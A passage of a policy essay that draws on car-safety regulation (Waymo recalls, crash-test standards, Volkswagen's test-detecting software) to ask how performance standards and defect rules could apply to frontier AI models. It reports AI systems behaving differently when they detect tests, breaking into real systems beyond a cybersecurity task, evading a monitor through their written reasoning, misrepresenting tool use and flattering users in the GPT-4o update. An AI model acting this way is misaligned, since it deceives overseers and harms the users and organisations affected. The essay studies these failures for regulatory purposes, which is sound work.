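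When Waymo's safety board decided on a recall in December, it considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The recall recorded a repair that the company had already made. Similarly, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than a version dated the previous November.

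Waymo's software update did not eliminate the violations. In Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Reuters reported that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo deployed the update, but the updated software had been in wide use for about a year and the faulty software for only about two months. The number of violations per school bus encountered would be a better measure of the update's effect.

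The flood recall began with one event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its cars the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It had no final remedy when it reported the defect in May. NHTSA marked its acknowledgement "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended report.

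The construction-zone recall followed a similar course. In April six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo improved how the software recognised construction zones and weighed hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. It began returning them to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

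*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in another three on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and says that Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall.

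In both the Cruise and Waymo cases, California acted before the company filed its recall. A regulator that controls permission to operate can withdraw that permission when it sees a danger. NHTSA normally has to establish a defect, and even then its usual remedy is a repair.

### Defects that depend on the situation

Counting failures, as in *Wheels*, works well for a part that breaks in some vehicles and lasts in others. Every Waymo car with the same software has the same fault, but the fault causes failures only in a particular situation. The useful rate is therefore the number of failures per school bus or closed lane encountered. The company can calculate this much more easily than NHTSA because it holds the driving data.

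A good overall safety record does not settle the matter either. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if that is true, the cars could still pose an unreasonable risk to children getting off a bus, and Waymo could remove that risk without giving up the other benefits. The overall record is more relevant to whether regulators should take the whole fleet off the road, since passengers might then travel with more dangerous drivers.

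How a manufacturer describes a defect also affects how people judge its remedy. Waymo's June recall concerned "freeway construction zones" and its November recall concerned "closed freeway lanes". Under the narrower description, the autumn incidents could look partly like a new defect, while under the broader one they look like the old defect after an inadequate repair. Takata's early recalls were similarly too narrow.

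Delivering software updates quickly has clear safety benefits, especially when the company owns every car. Waymo does not have to find owners or wait for them to book a repair, and it can keep its cars out of a dangerous situation while engineers work on the software. That restriction is an effective temporary remedy if the company can reliably identify the situation. A traditional manufacturer could hardly stop its customers from driving on freeways. But near-perfect completion rates are little evidence of safety if the update does not work, so the regulator has to put more effort into testing the remedy.

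### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA's main source of information on automated driving is a standing order it issued in June 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system like Autopilot is in use, or shortly afterwards. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes, but amendments that took effect in June 2025 gave them five. The amendments also ended the requirement to report some less serious crashes, including many in which a car using driver assistance needed towing but nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed. The law firm Covington (2026) describes the changes as modest.

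The order has produced useful evidence, including reports of 510 of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot review. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another driverless car company, after reviewing its crash reports and video of several incidents. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

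The reports depend on companies being candid. Cruise's first reports on the October 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission and to give NHTSA more information about its operations.

Some comparisons of the reports filed under the order are also misleading. The order does not collect the number of miles driven, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports. A company whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so it may appear more dangerous. NHTSA said it had not relied on a simple comparison of report counts when it judged Autopilot.

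The order covers only crashes, so it does not require a report when a car passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without a collision. NHTSA learned of the school bus problem from the media, and Austin's school district supplied many of the later examples. An order that also covered serious traffic violations could have alerted the agency sooner, although it would need a precise list of violations to keep staff from receiving too many reports of trivial ones.

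### No federal driving test

No federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA's proposals in the first half of 2026 mostly adapted existing standards to cars without human controls. Covington lists proposals to exempt such cars from requirements for windscreen wipers, defrosters and a visible gear display, and to move a tyre label that must now be on the "driver's side". The June proposal to remove the brake pedal requirement kept the existing limits on stopping distance, but NHTSA acknowledged that whether a car brakes at the right moment is "an independent question".

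That question matters most when there is no human driver. Current standards require a car to be able to stop within a certain distance, but no rule requires testing whether its software will brake for a school bus.

In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, the Biden administration's proposed voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak. NHTSA promised new guidance and faster exemptions for vehicles that do not meet existing standards. Zoox, which makes a robotaxi without manual controls, had applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards so it could charge for rides.

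Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and let companies remove manual controls. A separate bill on automated trucks passed a House committee in May. After two fatal crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked NHTSA to set standards for driver-assistance systems.

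In June 2026, a United Nations body approved a global regulation on automated driving, with American support. It is the closest thing to a ready-made model, but it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking. Rulemaking usually takes years, whereas Waymo replaced the software that controls how its cars respond to school buses within three weeks of deciding on a fix.

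### Revising standards after each crash

The legal scholar Kevin Fodouop proposed a way to close this gap in *The Road to Optimal Safety* (2023). Automated cars record crashes in great detail, and their developers already test software in simulations. Fodouop argues that NHTSA could use both to learn from each crash and revise its standards, an approach he calls "crash-adaptive regulation". He believes this would control risks better than lawsuits, because a federal rule binds every company while a court decides one dispute.

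For example, NHTSA could reconstruct the Cruise crash in a simulator and require every company's software to keep the car still after hitting a pedestrian. It could vary the speeds and positions so that companies could not pass by preparing for a single scene. Requiring companies to repeat all the tests before each release might also catch updates that bring back an old fault or create a new one. A school bus test of this kind might have caught Waymo's August 2025 change.

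The simulator would be the measuring instrument, so it would raise the same legal problem as the 1972 crash-test dummy. NHTSA would have to specify the simulated road, the sensor readings and the behaviour of other road users precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. It would also need evidence that passing the simulated test predicted safe driving on real roads.

Adding requirements would also be slow, because companies are entitled to notice of each new one and can challenge it in court. As a compromise, a standard could set the test method and pass criteria, and regulators could then add scenarios through a shorter process. Congress would probably have to authorise that process explicitly, since even updating the list of child seats for airbag tests takes a formal rule, and a new driving scenario could demand much more of manufacturers.

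## Could a performance standard for a frontier model be written?

A federal car standard has to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be objective enough for two laboratories to get the same result. AI law has nothing comparable yet. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reviewed the main AI rules in Europe, China and the United States and found that none of them defines acceptable risk as a number or gives a method for checking it.

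A standard could limit how often a model answers harmful requests when someone attacks its safeguards, how much it helps people with dangerous tasks, or how often it takes unauthorised actions while working as an agent. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files or sending emails.

### Harmful answers under attack

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises such a request, for instance as part of a role-play, to get past that training. A standard could specify a set of jailbreaks to test on every model and limit the share of harmful answers.

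The closest existing test comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced its main safety benchmark, lists creating standards and policies among its aims. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent each request plainly, then again disguised with known jailbreaks. A group of AI models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable, and again on whether it gave the user practical help. For most hazards, an answer that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe.

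The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones. For violent crimes, the rate rose from 1.56% (three answers out of 192) to 16.67%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. The researchers could not tell whether these models had detected the jailbreaks, had failed to understand the disguised requests, or had given answers that the judge misread.

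The need for safety is clear for hazards such as weapons and child sexual exploitation, but weaker for some others on the list, such as defamation. A limit looks practicable, since some models barely got worse under attack. However, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the standard would need a second limit, on refusals of harmless requests.

Objectivity is the main difficulty. When Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers, it had passed 16.4% of the answers labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. At that second error rate, a perfectly safe model would be scored as 37.9% unsafe, twice the average that the benchmark reported under attack. The judge must therefore have flagged safe answers less often in the main test, so nobody can use the error rate from the comparison to correct the scores. The human labels have limits too. Nine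 reviewers agreed closely on whether 40 sample answers were unsafe, but one person labelled the rest of the 859.

The judge plays the same role as the crash-test dummy did in the 1972 version of Standard 208. MLCommons deals with the judge's errors partly by grading most models against a reference model, so that errors common to both tend to cancel. This helps with ranking models, but a legal limit on unsafe answers needs a judge that measures the absolute rate of those answers.

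Chance also affects whether two laboratories agree. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model's true rate is 0.8%. On 264 random requests, the model has about a 35% chance of giving three or more unsafe answers and so failing. On 10,000 requests, its measured rate would fall between about 0.6% and 1.0% in 95% of tests, so it would nearly always pass. A developer could certify a model with confidence only if the test were large and the model's true rate were somewhat below the limit.

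### Help with dangerous tasks

A harmful answer may be useless to the person who asked for it, so a more relevant measure for weapons or serious crime is how much further someone gets with the model than without it. Researchers can test this in an "uplift" trial. They randomly give some participants the model and others only ordinary sources such as web search, then have both groups attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

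This candidate has the strongest safety case, because one success could kill many people. It is also the hardest to make repeatable, because the result depends on the participants' skill and on what they can already find online, which changes from year to year. Scoring answers directly is cheaper, but the nine MLCommons reviewers agreed less on how much practical help an answer gave (a reliability score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it was unsafe (0.88).

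Developers also count successes in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results that developers reported as zero or nearly zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google, in its Gemini report, allowed between 5 and 30, depending on the difficulty. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 23% of tests with five attempts, but in 79% of tests with 30.

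Results also vary with the testers' skill, because a weak team can fail to get dangerous help from a model that is capable of giving it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends first trying the team's method on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose the method succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it then fails on a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds on 85% of acceptable models, the same failure reduces the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and the success rate on acceptable models is hard to estimate, but Kaur notes that developers often have suitable reference models and almost never report how their testers did on them.

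A regulator could therefore already specify the number of attempts, the testers' resources and the reference model, but it has much less basis for deciding how much help should count as a failure.

### Unauthorised actions by agents

A test of an AI agent could begin with written permissions, such as allowing it to edit one folder and read a database but not to delete the database or send data outside the company. Testers would run the agent on thousands of tasks in a closed environment and calculate the share of runs in which it broke a rule. The computer's logs would record each deletion or transfer, so this measurement could be more objective than a judge's opinion of an answer. Violations would be harder to identify where permission depends on what the user probably meant.

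Real agents use systems that are constantly changing, which makes a realistic test hard to build. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one attempt. Before its employees began using coding agents based on GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested the model on 120,000 recorded sessions of employees using GPT-5.4 agents. Another model, with access to the original code and records of earlier responses, imitated the tools' responses, so GPT-5.5 did not act on live systems. A program comparing simulated sessions with real ones picked out the real one only about half the time, about as well as guessing. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

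A list of forbidden actions covers only the failures someone has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. In its classic form, the method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If 1,000 agent sessions contain five types of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next session contains a new type is about 5 in 1,000.

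Developers want to check this figure as they go and stop testing once it is low enough. With an ordinary statistical bound, each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Li and colleagues calculate a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks, and they apply it to records of real coding agents. The method measures only the chance of a new type of failure, and it treats a deleted database the same as a minor error. A standard would still need separate limits on known failures, stricter for the more serious ones.

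### The crash-physics objection

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) objects in principle to regulating AI through tests like these. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand a slower one, because engineers understand how speed, acceleration and the car's structure determine the result. No comparable theory predicts a model's answer to one prompt from its answer to another, so a good test result does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

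To demonstrate the problem, the researchers took 160 harmful requests and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters but not the meaning. They put every version to 11 models, which gave 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wording, and for one the difference was 20 points. Chance explains some of this variation but probably not all, since about a quarter of the comparisons between wordings were statistically significant. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models.

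Crash physics is less complete than the comparison implies. Airbags that protected an average man at 30 mph could kill a child, because engineers who knew how speed affects a crash could not predict from that what would happen to a smaller person. But they could identify size and seating position as the missing variables and add tests for them. Nobody has a similar list of variables to test for a frontier model, whose answer can change with the capitalization of a prompt.

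Standard 208 specifies a severe crash, but it doesn't predict how many people will die on the road either. Researchers later used accident records to check whether the protection it required saved lives. People could come to trust an AI test in the same way if models that did well on it went on to cause less harm. Showing this would take several generations of models and good incident data, and the link between test results and harm might not last as the models changed.

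### What random trials can prove

The best reply to the objection is that testers can estimate a failure rate without a theory of why failures happen, just as a factory inspector can estimate the share of faulty bolts from a random sample. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent random trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.0003, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

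At a billion uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, but the test cannot show that it is. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without failing once:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
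| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The two smaller sizes match existing benchmarks. Tests of those sizes can reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred uses, but a clean result is weak evidence against one that happens once in 10,000.

Much lower limits on the failure rate quickly become too expensive to verify by testing alone. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion this way takes roughly three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof rules out failure in 99% of uses, testers need to sample only the remaining 1%, and about 30 million runs are enough. Car manufacturers use crash physics in a similar way, so they do not have to crash a car at every speed. But exact proofs become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand artificial neurons,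 according to Levy and Perl, so they are little help with frontier models.

Levy and Perl still propose certification by sampling. A regulator would set an acceptable failure rate and define the range of inputs it applied to, and testers would calculate an upper bound on the system's failures within that range. Separating the political decision from the measurement is sensible, because no experiment can determine how many failures the public should accept. Their example, which applies aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours to an automatic braking system, is less convincing. To reach such low rates, their method assumes that the system's scores follow a bell curve, but they report that scores from language models often fail the check for this. The method's estimates came within 0.2 percentage points of the truth when the true figure was about 94%, which is no evidence that the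 method works at one in a billion.

### When trials do not resemble use

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail them together. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 trials are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 300,000 failures per billion uses to roughly a million.

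A more basic problem is that a test with no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate in use only if the test prompts resemble what users send. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. We should expect this of prompts written to provoke harm, but it means the benchmark results cannot give a failure rate for ordinary use.

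A random sample of ordinary use has the opposite weakness, because it includes few attacks. Even if only one attempt in a million finds a working jailbreak, the attacker can reuse and share it, and the average failure rate then no longer describes the risk. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. A regulator would therefore need a random sample to estimate everyday failures and a separate attack test to check the safeguards.

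*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. The researchers estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if the prompt had not yet produced one. The highest probabilities rose in a regular way as they added prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

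This method partly substitutes for crash physics, because it uses a small test to forecast the results of a larger one. A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a legal limit, and the method assumes that both sets of prompts are of the same kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that the forecast may be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks.

### Replaying real conversations

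OpenAI's simulations deal with this problem by testing models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. An AI judge checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, the researchers measured the same behaviour in real use and compared it with their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

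The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by at least that much between models, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. In one case, the researchers expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

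The simulation cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure slightly rarer than that could still happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. People may also use new models in ways that do not appear in old conversations.

Outside testers do not have OpenAI's data, so the company also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. A regulator could use public conversations to roughly check a developer's claims, but it would need access to private ones to enforce a precise limit.

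### Tests that wear out

A manufacturer that knows the barrier test in Standard 208 in advance still usually passes by building a car that protects the dummy. A developer that knows the exact prompts in an AI test, however, can train its model on them and improve the score without making the model much safer. This can also happen by accident if the prompts appear on web pages that are later collected as training data. The model may then refuse a request in familiar wording but answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

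MLCommons therefore does not publish its jailbreaks or the judge's configuration. This secrecy keeps the test useful for longer, but it would cause a legal problem under a system like the one for cars. Chrysler won its 1998 seat belt case because NHTSA had not told it where to place the block in the test. A developer that certifies its own model similarly needs to know what the test requires, and it cannot reproduce a test whose judge is secret.

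A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scoring rules, the judge, the method for producing prompts and a practice set, and to keep only the final prompts secret. Standard 208 similarly requires a car to pass at any speed within a range, and the manufacturer does not know which speed NHTSA will choose. A developer could train a model to exploit a published judge's mistakes, so the regulator would need to check a sample of the judge's decisions against human reviewers each time the test is run.

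The regulator would also have to replace the prompts and jailbreaks regularly, which would make results hard to compare over time. In an earlier version of the MLCommons test, jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in the 2026 version. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this drop as progress, because the models, prompts, jailbreaks and judge had all changed. The regulator could run the old and new versions on the same models, then adjust the limit so that the new test did not accidentally relax or tighten the law.

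### Volkswagen, and models that recognise tests

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software relied on signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

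Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American penalties. The Environmental Protection Agency certifies cars' emissions before sale, but this approval had not prevented the fraud because the agency had relied on the same laboratory tests.

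Recent research has found that many AI models can also distinguish tests from real use better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of this distinction in the internal activity of all six models it studied. This matters for a standard if it changes how models behave. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. In other experiments, altering the part of a model's internal activity linked to recognising tests changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they treat recognising a test and acting on it as the same thing.

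A model can learn during training to behave differently in tests than in real use without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat. A ban on deliberate cheating would not be enough. Measuring the product in conditions close to real use, which is how Volkswagen was caught, would protect better. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of those from some traditional benchmarks. A regulator could also buy access to a hosted model through an ordinary account, as NHTSA buys cars from dealers, and compare the results with those the developer submitted.

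### Safety of the whole system

Even a repeatable test that no model recognised as a test would measure only the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety belongs to the whole system in use, including the people and organisations around the software, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The title refers to Nader's book and to AUC, or "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model separates one category from another.

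Their clearest example is a program that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past treatment. Black patients had received less treatment for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. A performance standard that measured how accurately the program predicted costs would have missed the problem. They also describe how Boeing cited a subsystem's good record on a military tanker as evidence that it was safe on the 737 MAX, where it worked differently and contributed to fatal crashes.

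This is a good reason not to treat a test result as proof that a product is safe, but a weaker argument against having the test. Nader also saw road deaths as the result of a larger system, yet the reform he inspired worked largely by regulating one component, the car. Kroll and colleagues accept that component tests are necessary. A standard should therefore test the model together with the filters, tools and instructions that users will get, and leave the organisation around it to other rules, such as those that require a company to have and follow a safety plan.

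### What a regulator could write now

The most feasible first standard is a limit on a few specified actions by agents, such as deleting protected files or sending out confidential data against written instructions. A limit of one violation in 1,000 runs would be practical to check. With 10,000 independent runs, a developer could have up to four violations and still show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit. Certification would cover only the kinds of task tested. The limit would also be too weak for actions that could cause a disaster, which the developer should block by other means.

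A limit on harmful answers could follow for a few severe hazards once the judge that scores the answers is reliable. If courts applied the reasoning of the 1972 crash-test dummy ruling to an AI law, the limit would have to wait until the judge had much lower error rates than the one MLCommons used. The statute should also say that a test counts as objective if different laboratories' results agree within a stated margin, because random trials will never produce identical results.

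A regulator could standardise how developers measure a model's help with dangerous tasks before it sets a limit on that help. Developers would use the same number of attempts, test their methods on a reference model and report exact counts of trials and failures. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from developers of frontier models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both.

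## What would count as a defect in a learned model?

The 1966 Act's definition of a defect includes "performance", so NHTSA can act on how a product behaves without finding the mistake behind it. This suits a trained model, whose behaviour no engineer wrote. NHTSA's 2016 guidance also gives it an easier route for software, counting a hazard as a defect once investigators know its root cause (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2016). But developers rarely know the root cause of a learned behaviour, so a regulator would usually have to rely on the number of failures, as the government did in *Wheels*. Judges devised that test for a part that breaks, and it needs some adapting to fit a model.

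### Faults in identical copies

If a supplier casts a few thousand car wheels from poor metal, a recall can cover those wheels alone. But all copies of a model's weights are identical, so a fault in the weights is a design fault that every copy shares. Outputs still vary with the input and with chance, because most services choose each word partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a safe answer one day and a harmful one the next.

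An investigator therefore has to count failures per use, not per item sold. Engineers can compare a broken wheel with a sound one, but a faulty model has no sound copy. The closest substitutes are an earlier version, a rival's model or a version that the developer could have trained instead. American courts often make a similar comparison in cases about faulty designs, when they consider whether the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative.

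### How many failures are too many?

Every model fails on some input, so a single bad answer cannot be enough to show a defect. The *Wheels* test also depends on how much safety is at stake, which is especially important at the scale of AI services. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each sent ten messages a week, a failure in one message per million would happen 5,000 times a week. That many rude replies would be trivial, but that many replies encouraging suicidal people to harm themselves would be alarming. The threshold for a defect should fall as the possible harm rises, as it did for the steering failures in *Pitman Arms*.

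The failure rate also depends on which uses the investigator counts. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. When the company later recreated the circumstances in a simulation, one of the models involved took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The first rate is low because the dangerous situation seldom arose, while the second measures how the model behaved once it was in that situation. A regulator would need both rates, because a change in how people use the model could make a rare situation common.

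### Attacks and other foreseeable misuse

The rule on foreseeable misuse would cover jailbreaks. Developers routinely test for them, so they are at least as foreseeable as campers on pickup trucks. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) sorted 283 reported failures of AI and similar systems into types, with failure under deliberate attack and missing safety features as two separate types.

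For a model, the *Wheels* defence of unforeseeable abuse could depend on how much effort an attack takes. The safeguard is defective if anyone can paste a prompt from a web forum and get serious help with a weapon. The developer has a much better defence if getting the same help takes a team of specialists several weeks. But an attack that was unforeseeable in March may be widely shared by June, so a model could become defective without any change to its weights.

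Unlike careless truck owners, attackers are trying to cause the failure, and the likely victim is somebody else, which favours a stricter rule. An attacker's misconduct is a good reason for denying the attacker compensation, but not for leaving the public unprotected.

### Weights, instructions, filters or the whole service

People who use a hosted model receive more than its weights. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of written instructions that accompanies every conversation, and may also filter requests and answers. It also supplies the software through which the model uses tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how much these additions can matter. In a test of how readily a model would break into computer systems outside its task, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the system prompt and software from its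 public service. The same weights could therefore be defective in one product and acceptable in another.

Car law covers both vehicles and equipment, such as Takata's inflators. An AI law could similarly treat the weights as equipment and the service as the vehicle. The test for a defect in an open-weight model would then apply mainly to its weights, because people who download it can leave out everything else. For a hosted model, the test would apply mainly to the service that the public uses.

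Some faults in the weights should still count as defects even when a model has good filters, because a fault can sometimes make a filter fail. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring programs would have detected the most serious of its 2026 incidents. When the monitor read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the targets as simulated, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

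### Three possible yardsticks

A regulator could measure a model against its developer's published specification, the failure rates of comparable models, or a general standard of unreasonable risk.

The specification is the easiest standard to apply, because a developer can hardly object to being held to what it wrote. But a test based on the specification alone would reward developers for promising little. Raji and colleagues point out that a product can meet its vendor's specification and still be inadequate for its task. Some departures from a specification also have nothing to do with safety.

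Comparing a system with its peers works well for finding outliers, such as Autopilot, but poorly for finding faults that a whole industry shares. It also requires a common test, which developers of frontier models mostly lack.

Unreasonable risk is the yardstick closest to the 1966 Act. A regulator would consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and what it would cost to avoid, whatever other companies do. The outcome is less predictable because it takes judgement. A regulator could make it more predictable by using the other two yardsticks as evidence, since a broken promise suggests that the developer saw the risk, and a safer rival suggests that the developer could have avoided it.

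### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, and the model supplied them.

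The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than its testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

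It began monitoring the update over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see from users' feedback and its own data that something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main training measure that kept sycophancy in check. One change added a new measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

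The update was defective by the developer's specification, because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But a model that only praised bad poetry would also be defective by that standard, so failing it would not establish a safety defect.

The previous version of GPT-4o was a more useful comparison than rival models. OpenAI described the update as noticeably more sycophantic, and the company went back to the old version with little difficulty. A comparison with rivals would have settled nothing at the time, because OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophancy for GPT-4o or for any rival.

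That low cost strengthens the case for unreasonable risk. OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky conduct, and many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The eating disorder example came from a user who was pretending, so it shows a hazard but no injury. *Pitman Arms* did not require an injury, and a regulator could reasonably have found a safety defect in how the model answered vulnerable people. To be confident in that finding, the regulator would have needed to know how often the model gave such answers.

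The episode is also evidence against judging a model by whether it pleases its users, since many users who tried the faulty version preferred it.

### The 2026 break-ins

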